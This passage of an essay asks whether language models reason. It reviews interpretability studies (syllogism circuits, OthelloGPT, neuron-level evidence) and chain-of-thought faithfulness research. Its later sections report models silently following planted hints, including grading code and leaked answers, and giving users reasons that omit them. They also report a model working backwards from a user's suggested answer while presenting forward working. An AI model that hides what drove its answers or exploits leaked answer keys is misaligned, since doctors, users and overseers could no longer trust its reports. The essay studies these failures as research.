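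The network kept its earlier shortcut. When the answer was on the first line, it still usually sent that number straight to the end in an early layer, and the general mechanism overrode the shortcut only when necessary. Finding a shortcut inside a network therefore doesn't prove that the network lacks a better method.

Wu and colleagues say the network learned a general solution for chains of any depth, but their evidence doesn't establish this. Their test programs came from the same generator as the training programs, and none needed more than four steps. The network has only 12 layers, and since later steps happen in later layers, it would presumably fail on a long enough chain. A test with five or six steps would show whether the mechanism works on any chains longer than those in training.

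Even so, this is the best evidence here of a step that works regardless of its content. Going from "w = j" and "j = 2" to "w = 2" uses much the same principle as the argument that the Tortoise refused to accept. The network's weights apply this principle to whichever letters appear, without any line that states it. Millière and Buckner count this as a clear case of what Shea has in mind. The network also uses the activity at each position as a memory it can search by name, which supplies the store of particulars that Shea thought a basic deep network lacked.

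It is less certain whether the network meets Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's standard. Its separate codes for names and numbers are some evidence of parts with their own roles, like the parts of a sentence. Millière and Buckner leave open whether the format is sentence-like enough, and whether the rule would hold in enough other circumstances to count as built in. They also describe a minimal standard, based on Buckner's work, that requires only general procedures that respond to structure. The network seems to meet this standard, though it lacks the kind of goals that made the lioness an easy case.

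### All pilots are blond

Wu's network learned only these programs, but a language model trained on ordinary text also learns what the world is like, and this can interfere with its logic. In *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024) studied how GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019, completes arguments such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are". They counted an answer as right if the model preferred C to B, which it did about two-thirds of the time.

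They traced the answer to a *circuit*, a small part of the network that produces a particular behaviour. It works roughly as follows:

1. Early in the process, the model leans towards B, because B came after "All A are" in the first premise.
2. Some attention heads pick up that B occurs in both premises.
3. Another head lowers the score of B.
4. Further heads carry C to the end of the text, where it overtakes B.

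When Kim and colleagues replaced the output of these heads with an average, so that it no longer depended on the argument, the model did worse. When they kept these heads and averaged out all the others, the model did as well as before. The circuit was therefore necessary and sufficient for arguments with letters. This remained true when they used numbers instead of letters, or "Each … is" instead of "All … are".

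They then tried arguments with real words, some with true premises ("All men are humans. All humans are mortal") and some with false ones ("All pilots are people. All people are blond"). The circuit was still necessary for both kinds, but it was sufficient only when the premises were true.

Kim and colleagues attribute the failure to world knowledge in other attention heads, and Millière and Buckner likewise report that such knowledge can override the circuit. The sufficiency test is weak evidence for this, because averaging out the other heads should have helped if they were only interfering. The failure may instead mean that the model needs some of those heads to deal with false premises.

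A second experiment gives better support. In the argument about pilots, the model should prefer "blond" to "people" even if another group replaces "pilots". Changing the first term made almost no difference on average when the arguments used letters. When they used words, it greatly reduced the preference for the right answer, though the effect varied a lot from case to case.

This makes it hard to say whether the circuit contains a rule in Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's sense. On their account, a belief can't stop a built-in rule. If GPT-2's information that people aren't all blond stops the circuit, then the circuit doesn't seem to contain such a rule. But the circuit was still necessary when the premises were false, so it may have been working as usual while something else in the network had a stronger effect on the output.

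The rule may also be the wrong one. Dropping the repeated term and giving the other one works for this form. But applied to "All A are B. All C are B. Therefore, all A are", it would give C, which doesn't follow. Kim and colleagues tried the circuit only on 15 valid forms, so their results don't show what it does with a fallacy like this one. Berkeley's network had a similar gap. A faulty rule could still meet Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's criterion. When the terms are letters, the circuit also comes close to passing Shea's test, because it works the same way whichever letters appear.

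The circuit was necessary and sufficient for all four forms on which GPT-2 was right at least 60% of the time; on the worst form, it was right only 4% of the time. Other models had related mechanisms. Llama 3.2, with a billion weights, was right on 100% of the arguments with letters, 81% of those with true premises and 70% of those with false ones. Larger versions of GPT-2 also suppressed the repeated term, but their attention heads contributed in more complicated ways. Such a circuit may therefore be harder to isolate in today's much larger models.

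### A board that the network never saw

In the board game Othello, a player may place a disc only where it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. The network OthelloGPT learned to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, and more than 99% of its predictions are legal. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) emphasises that the network was never given the rules or shown the board.

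*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) recounts early attempts to find out whether OthelloGPT kept track of the board. Simple probes trained to classify discs as black or white made errors more than 20% of the time. Neel Nanda and colleagues then trained the same kind of probe to classify discs as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player about to move, and it was right more than 99% of the time. A probe may therefore fail only because the network holds the information in a different form from the one being tested.

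Researchers changed the network's activity for one square so that it stood for a disc of the other colour. The predicted moves changed to ones that would be legal on the altered board, so the network seems to have a map of the board and to rely on it.

But Millière and Buckner report that later work found a "bag of heuristics" instead of a single consistent method for keeping the map. The network combines many local rules, which sometimes conflict, into a reliable prediction. Singh and colleagues' results fit this description. In one layer, they described 913 of the 2,048 units well using short rules about particular squares, such as "this square is empty, the next one on the diagonal is theirs, and the one after that is mine".

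To test such rules, they switched off the units for one pattern that makes a square legal. Away from the centre of the board, the probability of that move dropped below 1% of its earlier value in 7.7% of cases. When the move was legal because of a different pattern, this happened in only 0.8% of cases. The units therefore do roughly what their rules describe. But the probability usually fell much less than this, so other mechanisms must contribute too.

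A person needs only one rule for the whole board. A network with a separate rule for each diagonal is more like the lookup table for modus ponens. Each rule leads from facts about certain squares to a conclusion about one of them, and applies to no other part of the board. Most of these steps would not count as inference under a strict use of Shea's distinction, but they could on Laukaityte and Colombo's account.

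*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* describes the same network as having learned a hidden internal model of the board and the rules. The two descriptions conflict less than they seem to, because the local rules operate mostly in later layers and depend on a board state that earlier layers have built up. It is still disputed whether anything in the network corresponds to the general rule of Othello. There is also no evidence that the network uses the board state to look ahead, but it learned from random games, where looking ahead would not have helped.

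Researchers still use OthelloGPT. *From States to Dynamics* (November 2026) examines how to detect rule violations in a version with 25.3 million weights, trained on 20 million games. Results from a network of this size show what training can produce, but not how the models that found the proofs of 2026 work, which are many times larger. Studdiford and Lupyan's interventions this year involved more recent models, but finding which units affect an answer doesn't show the path from the premises to that answer.

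### A family tree and a photograph of one

A genealogy program stores people and the relations between them as separate items, so when a user adds a child to a family tree, the program can list the child's cousins. A photograph of the tree contains the same information, but nobody can add a child to it and get a list of cousins.

Klein (2025), in *What Do Language Models Model?*, draws a similar distinction between representing structure and having structured representations. In his view, something is a list or a tree because of what can be done with it and what stays the same when this is done. He divides formats into three families. In the simplest, such as a set, order doesn't matter. A *linear* format, such as a list, puts its items in one fixed order. A *supralinear* format, such as a family tree, has more structure than a single order can provide.

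Klein accepts that language models represent facts about grammar, since their output would otherwise be hard to explain. But he argues that human thought needs supralinear formats, and that transformers, the design behind today's language models, support linear ones at best. He bases his claim about transformers on what their design keeps constant as activity passes from layer to layer. He is careful to avoid the redescription fallacy, and he doesn't think his conclusion makes language models trivial, because he says they have also learned to use language, though by very different means from humans.

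If he is right, finding the structure of a sentence in a model's activity with a probe doesn't show that the model has the discursive representations that Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum require. The probe might be like a person reading the photograph. Even successful interventions can show that a model uses information about structure without showing what format the information is in.

Wu's network followed only the chain of names it needed, and a single chain is a kind of list, so the network isn't a clear counterexample to Klein, even though its programs contain branching chains. Wu and colleagues suggest that it didn't keep track of the whole program. Mallory argues in *Formats of representation in large language models* that one network may contain several formats. This is a more general difficulty for Klein, because a whole model may then have no single format.

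It is also unclear how much inference needs a supralinear format. The machine with a single rule for modus ponens could work with symbols in a row, though sentences with clauses inside other clauses might well need more structure. Klein limits his argument to very simple language models, and he released the paper as a draft that he wasn't entirely happy with, though he stands by the general argument. For now, his argument is a good reason to be cautious about the strictest standard, but it does little to weaken Shea's.

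### Neurons as reasons

Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025), in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, calculate how strongly a neuron "speaks for" a proposition, such as "this image shows a 3". They run the network on a sample of inputs and record the neuron's activity on each one in a list called its *reasons vector*.

They then give more weight to the inputs on which the neuron is more active, multiplying each input's probability by e^a, where a is the neuron's activity. The strength is half the logarithm of the resulting change in the odds:

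strength = ½ ln (new odds / old odds)

Suppose the sample has four images, two of which show a 3. The neuron's activity is 2 and 1 on the 3s, and 1 and 0 on the other images. The old odds that an image shows a 3 are even. The new odds are

(e² + e¹) : (e¹ + e⁰) = 10.1 : 3.7

or about 2.7 to 1, which gives a strength of 0.5. A negative result would mean that the neuron speaks against the proposition. To get the strength of a group of neurons, Hornischer and Leitgeb add their vectors and do the same calculation.

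The researchers tried this on a small network that recognises handwritten digits, using 1,024 images. Neurons in later layers generally gave stronger evidence for or against a digit than those in earlier layers. The researchers then took the 20 neurons in one layer that gave the strongest evidence against the digit in an image, and pushed their activity in the opposite direction. For nine of the ten digits, this changed the network's answer every time. Getting the network to give a particular wrong digit was harder, and worked about 60% of the time for seven of the ten digits.

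In this network, the strengths were a good guide to what the neurons do, but strengths alone don't show that a neuron does anything. If an engineer cut all of a neuron's connections to later layers, its activity on the sample, and therefore its strength, would stay the same, although it could no longer affect the answer. The calculation measures how well a neuron's activity would serve as evidence for somebody who could observe it. Such evidence is closer to a normative reason than to a motivating one, and only the interventions show whether the network uses it.

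The strength also depends on the sample. Suppose the hospital used to send its sickest patients to the old scanner, and one neuron responds only to that scanner's images. In a sample from those years, the neuron's activity would be evidence of a tumour. If the hospital then assigned patients to scanners at random, the strength of that evidence in a new sample would fall to about zero, even though the network hadn't changed. If the neuron affects the diagnosis, it would continue to do so. To respond to the scanner as a reason, the network would have to stop treating it as a sign of illness once it no longer was one. It can't, because its weights are fixed and nothing in the image indicates the new policy.

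## Using the reasons a system gives as evidence

A doctor who can't look inside the hospital's system could still read the reasons it gives. Suppose a language model writes in a scan report that a shadow on the left lung is probably a tumour because it is two centimetres wide with ragged edges. That may be a good reason to suspect a tumour, but the doctor also needs to know whether the model reached that conclusion because of the shadow.

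The text may have contributed to the diagnosis. If the model wrote down the shadow's width and then used that figure, a different figure could have led to a different diagnosis. Or the diagnosis may have come from something else, such as a remark in the referral letter, without the text affecting it. If the doctor asked for reasons after the model had given its diagnosis, the explanation can't have produced that diagnosis, though it could still correctly describe what did.

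### Hints that change the answer

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues tested how often a model's chain of thought mentions something that changed its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to one of the options. In one version the user said they thought the answer was A, and in another the prompt included grading code that revealed an answer. When a model switched to the hinted option, the researchers checked whether its chain of thought acknowledged using the hint. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

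These rates cover only the answers that changed. If a hint changes 40 answers out of 200, and the chains of thought for 10 of those 40 acknowledge it, the rate is 25%. When a chain leaves out the hint, the reasons in it can't fully explain the changed answer, because the model could have thought of the same reasons without the hint, yet it chose a different option when the hint was absent.

Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint, and collected 10,276 changed answers. Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hint least often (39.7%) and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale most often (89.9%). Across models, the hint was acknowledged 79.4% of the time when it was an answer obtained through "unauthorized access", 53.9% when it was a professor's opinion, and 35.5% when it was the model's own supposed earlier answer.

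DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice the figure from Chen and colleagues. Young suggests the scores differ because his hints were more explicit, the model may have been updated, and his judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement. In a companion paper, Young (2026) argues that such a rate isn't an objective property of a model. Different ways of classifying the same 10,276 reasoning chains gave overall rates from 69.7% to 82.6%.

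*Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a repeat on thirty models, includes a case that shows why judges disagree. The question was about an 87-year-old woman who refused insulin, knowing that she would die without it. The hint was a line of grading code that marked option B as correct, which was to ask a court to appoint a guardian. In its private working, R1 kept concluding that the answer was C, to offer the insulin and let her refuse, but it also kept returning to the code and at one point wrote "I'll go with that, but I need to reason". Its response to the user defended B as a prudent safeguard and didn't mention the code. One judge, Claude Opus 4.8, decided that R1 had acknowledged relying on the hint, while an older one, Claude 3 Opus, decided that it hadn't.

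A doctor who read only the final response would have seen no sign of the code. Young found the same gap with a rough keyword search. About 87.5% of the private reasoning mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did.

The thirty models included Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, both released in 2026. Every model still followed some of the hints, although Anthropic had written that some of its recent models hardly used such hints any more. All thirty acknowledged wrong hints more often than right ones, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Part of this gap came from questions that a model sometimes got right on a second try without any hint, and leaving these out reduced it to 19 points. A right hint may also lead a model to an argument that works without the hint. The GPT-5.6 models rarely mentioned the hints they followed, but their developer releases only a summary of the chain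 of thought, which may have left out such mentions.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for such cases without planting hints, by checking for inconsistent answers to ordinary questions. For example, a model might say yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, say yes again when asked the reverse, and give a plausible argument each time.

### What a missing hint shows

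Leaving out a hint doesn't make the rest of a chain of thought false. Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test confuses an incomplete explanation with an unfaithful one. A network does many things at once, so any account of them as a sequence of sentences leaves something out. In some models, more than half of the chains that failed the hint test passed other measures of faithfulness.

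*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* gives a similar account of how a hint works. The model makes many small choices as it writes, and the hint can influence each of them without appearing in the text. A doctor might be influenced in a similar way if a colleague told her that a scan looked like cancer. She would study the shadow, find its edges more worrying than she otherwise would, and cite them in her report. She wouldn't have made up her reasons afterwards, but a reader who knew about the colleague would trust the report less.

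Lindsey and colleagues traced such a case inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the user said they had got 4. The model can't calculate that cosine directly. It wrote that the cosine was 0.8, as if it had worked forwards, but its internal features showed it dividing 4 by 5. When the researchers changed the user's answer, the chain of thought changed to arrive at the new one. On a problem the model could do, which needed the square root of 0.64, it calculated the root and got the right result whatever the user suggested.

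The written working for the cosine was misleading, but the model may still have done something like inference. If the final answer is 4 and the last step multiplies by 5, the number before it must be 0.8. That argument is good, although its evidence is bad, and it differs from the one the model presented.

### Working that the answer needs

The hand-built version of BERT could manage only ten steps because it had to answer in one pass through its layers. Millière and Buckner note that a model cannot solve some problems with many dependent steps in a single pass, but can solve them if it is able to write out its working.

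Take this rule, in which each round needs the result of the one before. Start with 3, multiply by 83, add 15 and keep the remainder after dividing by 97. Do this three times, then take the remainder after dividing by 4. The results are

3 → 70 → 5 → 42 → 2

and if the options are numbered from 0, 2 means option C.

Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, gave eleven models hints hidden in rules. They built on earlier work that distinguishes a chain of thought that computes the answer from one that rationalises an answer the model already has. All eleven models followed simple hints more often than chance, and often didn't mention them. When the hint took a calculation to decode, most of the models hardly ever followed it without showing the calculation. They may have been unable to decode it silently, or less willing to use a hint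 once they had spelled it out. Dhoot and colleagues say their experiment can't separate these two explanations.

They also measured how much the working helped by comparing how often each model decoded a rule with and without it. With written working, almost every model could decode almost every rule. Without it, OLMo3-32B solved 83% of the puzzles with one constraint, such as "not A, and in an odd position". It solved 28% with two constraints and 4% with three.

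Models differed greatly in how much they needed to write out their working. When the rule was to multiply two large numbers and take the remainder after dividing by 4, GPT-5.5's accuracy fell by 44 to 56 points without written working, while Claude Opus 4.8's fell by at most 12. Opus may not have done the whole multiplication, because the remainder depends only on the last two digits of each number. Models also tended to write out calculations they could have done silently, so the presence of written working doesn't prove that the answer needed it.

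Even when a model needs its written working to reach an answer, that working may not function as the English argument it resembles. *State over Tokens* (2025) describes the tokens as carrying the state of a computation from one pass to the next, whatever they mean to a human reader. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) reports that removing everything from the working except numbers and symbols made little difference to performance, so the model seems to have needed the intermediate results more than the sentences around them.

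METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* likewise recommends treating a chain of thought as a scratchpad instead of a story about the model's reasoning. Whether the model uses a scratchpad entry is something an experimenter can test. She could change the 70 in the example to 71 and let the model continue. If it used the new number correctly, the rest would run

71 → 88 → 44 → 0

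and the answer would change from C to A. If the model still answered C, the number on the page wasn't what determined its answer. Young describes an earlier study by Lanham and colleagues, who cut chains of thought short or added mistakes to them. How much this affected the answers depended on the task.

### Mazes with the wrong working

Working that has nothing to do with the problem can also help. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained small language models from scratch to find paths through mazes of 30 by 30 squares. Some models were trained on mazes and solutions alone, and others were also trained on the working of A*, a standard search method. A* keeps a list of squares to explore and repeatedly picks the one with the lowest score, which is the number of steps taken to reach the square plus an estimate of the number still to go.

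For a third group, the researchers shuffled the working, so that each maze came with its correct solution but the working for a different maze. All three groups trained on 500,000 examples.

| Working in the training examples | Solved, mazes like those in training | Solved, cave-like mazes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 0.1% |
| For the same maze | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| For a different maze | 83.3% | 11.7% |

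The models trained on shuffled working never produced valid working for the maze they were given, but they did about as well as those trained on the correct working, or better. When the researchers trained on a looser type of maze, the shuffled models' advantage on caves was larger, at 95.4% against 62.1%. Further training that rewarded only correct solutions raised accuracy further, but the shuffled models' working remained invalid.

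It is unclear why irrelevant working helps so much. It gives the network extra passes before answering, and the network might use these for a calculation that doesn't appear in the text. The working may also have helped during training by giving the network more practice with the format. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that consistent working matters more than correct working, because shuffling only a small share of the examples made performance worse.

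The result is a strong objection to assuming that working must be meaningful because it improves the answers, but it doesn't show that models trained on correct working ignore it. On familiar mazes, 97.7% of those models' correct solutions came with completely valid working. This fell to 51.8% on the hardest mazes in a separate test, but a single illegal step made the whole record invalid. A model that made one such error may still have used the rest of its working, as a person may after one slip in a long calculation.

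The maze experiment is also consistent with the evidence that some problems need written steps. A network may need the extra computation that writing steps allows, without needing the steps to be true. For the repeated rule, we can expect the written numbers to matter because each round depends on the previous result. Nobody has shown what the shuffled working did in the maze experiment.

### Explaining 36 + 59

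Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 95 when asked for 36 + 59. Lindsey and colleagues found that it computes the answer along parallel paths. One estimates the sum at around 92, while another uses 6 + 9 to find that the last digit is 5. Combining these results gives 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

When asked how it got the answer, the model describes the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9, write the 5, carry the 1 and add the tens. This is a sound argument that 95 is correct, so the model has given a normative reason for its answer. But the model did not produce the answer this way. It presumably learned to add by being trained to get sums right, and learned to explain addition from text in which people explain it, and nothing forced its explanation to match its method.

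Other models also add in unfamiliar ways. Kantamneni and Tegmark found in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix, shaped like a coiled spring, and they propose that the models add by rotating it. Goodfire's *A geometric calculator* describes a part of Llama 3.1 8B that represents a number by its positions on several circles and solves a smaller problem on each one. On a circle with ten positions, for instance, 6 + 8 gives 4.

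Whether any of this is inference depends on the standard, as it did for the network that followed chains of equations. The model's description of carrying the 1 is very weak evidence either way, because the model would have produced the same description if it had used the school method.

### Snakes, essays and earrings

People also misreport the causes of what they do. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviews many psychological experiments in which this happened. In one, people who were afraid of snakes looked at slides while listening to what they thought was their own heartbeat. The beat sped up when they saw the word "shock", which was followed by an electric shock, but not when they saw snakes. Afterwards they went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who knew that the sounds weren't their heartbeat. Yet when the experimenters asked how frightened they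 were of snakes, the two groups' answers did not differ.

In another experiment, people wrote essays against their own opinions and came to agree more with what they had written. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they reported their new opinion, unaware that it had changed.

Nisbett and Wilson propose that people explain their behaviour by asking what would plausibly have caused it, much as an observer might. People's reports are therefore right when the real cause is noticeable and plausible, and wrong otherwise. If so, even a correct report may be a good guess instead of an observation of the person's own mind. Critics have replied that people have access to some of their mental processes, and that psychologists should study when they have it.

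Choice blindness is a more striking example. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people two photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. Sometimes they used a conjuring trick to hand over the other photograph instead. Most people didn't notice the swap, and many gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. One man said he liked earrings, although the woman he had picked wasn't wearing any.

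The earrings can't have been the reason for his choice, but that doesn't show that he can't draw conclusions from premises, or even that he had no reason for preferring the first face. Nisbett and Wilson go further. They describe many of the responses they reviewed as based on inference, and write that people sometimes can't report "that an inferential process of any kind has occurred". The people with the snakes may have reasoned that a steady heartbeat meant they weren't very afraid, and then been unable to report that reasoning.

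The same applies to Claude's account of 36 + 59. A false explanation shows that the process that produced it had no reliable access to the process that produced the answer, but it doesn't show what the latter process was. Such cases are a bigger problem for those who hold, with Boghossian, that a reasoner can become aware of why she draws a conclusion than for those who define inference by the kind of process involved, though the awareness standard would also count against the people.

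The comparison with people works best for explanations given after the answer. A chain of thought comes before the answer, so it is more like a person's long division on paper, where each line may depend on the one before. It can still be misleading, as in the cosine example, but an experimenter can change the written steps and see what effect that has.

### Checking a stated reason

A stated reason is therefore more useful as a prediction to test than as testimony. If the model's report cites the shadow's ragged edges as the reason for suspecting a tumour, the doctor could submit a copy of the scan in which an engineer has smoothed only those edges, and then the original scan without the referral letter. If smoothing the edges lowers the model's estimate and removing the letter doesn't, the report was probably right about what mattered.

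If the model gives the same diagnosis without the ragged edges, they may still have contributed to the original diagnosis. The model may have had a second reason that was enough on its own, just as it had more than one path from Dallas to Austin. To find out, she would need to remove the other likely reasons too, or have someone intervene on the model's internal states.

A patient who only wants to know whether the edges are a good reason to suspect a tumour doesn't need to know what caused the model's diagnosis. The doctor can answer the patient's question by looking at the scan. Brandom likewise holds that giving a reason commits a speaker to defending it, whatever caused the original claim. But if the referral letter produced the diagnosis, the model may write an equally convincing paragraph about the edges of a harmless shadow on the next scan.
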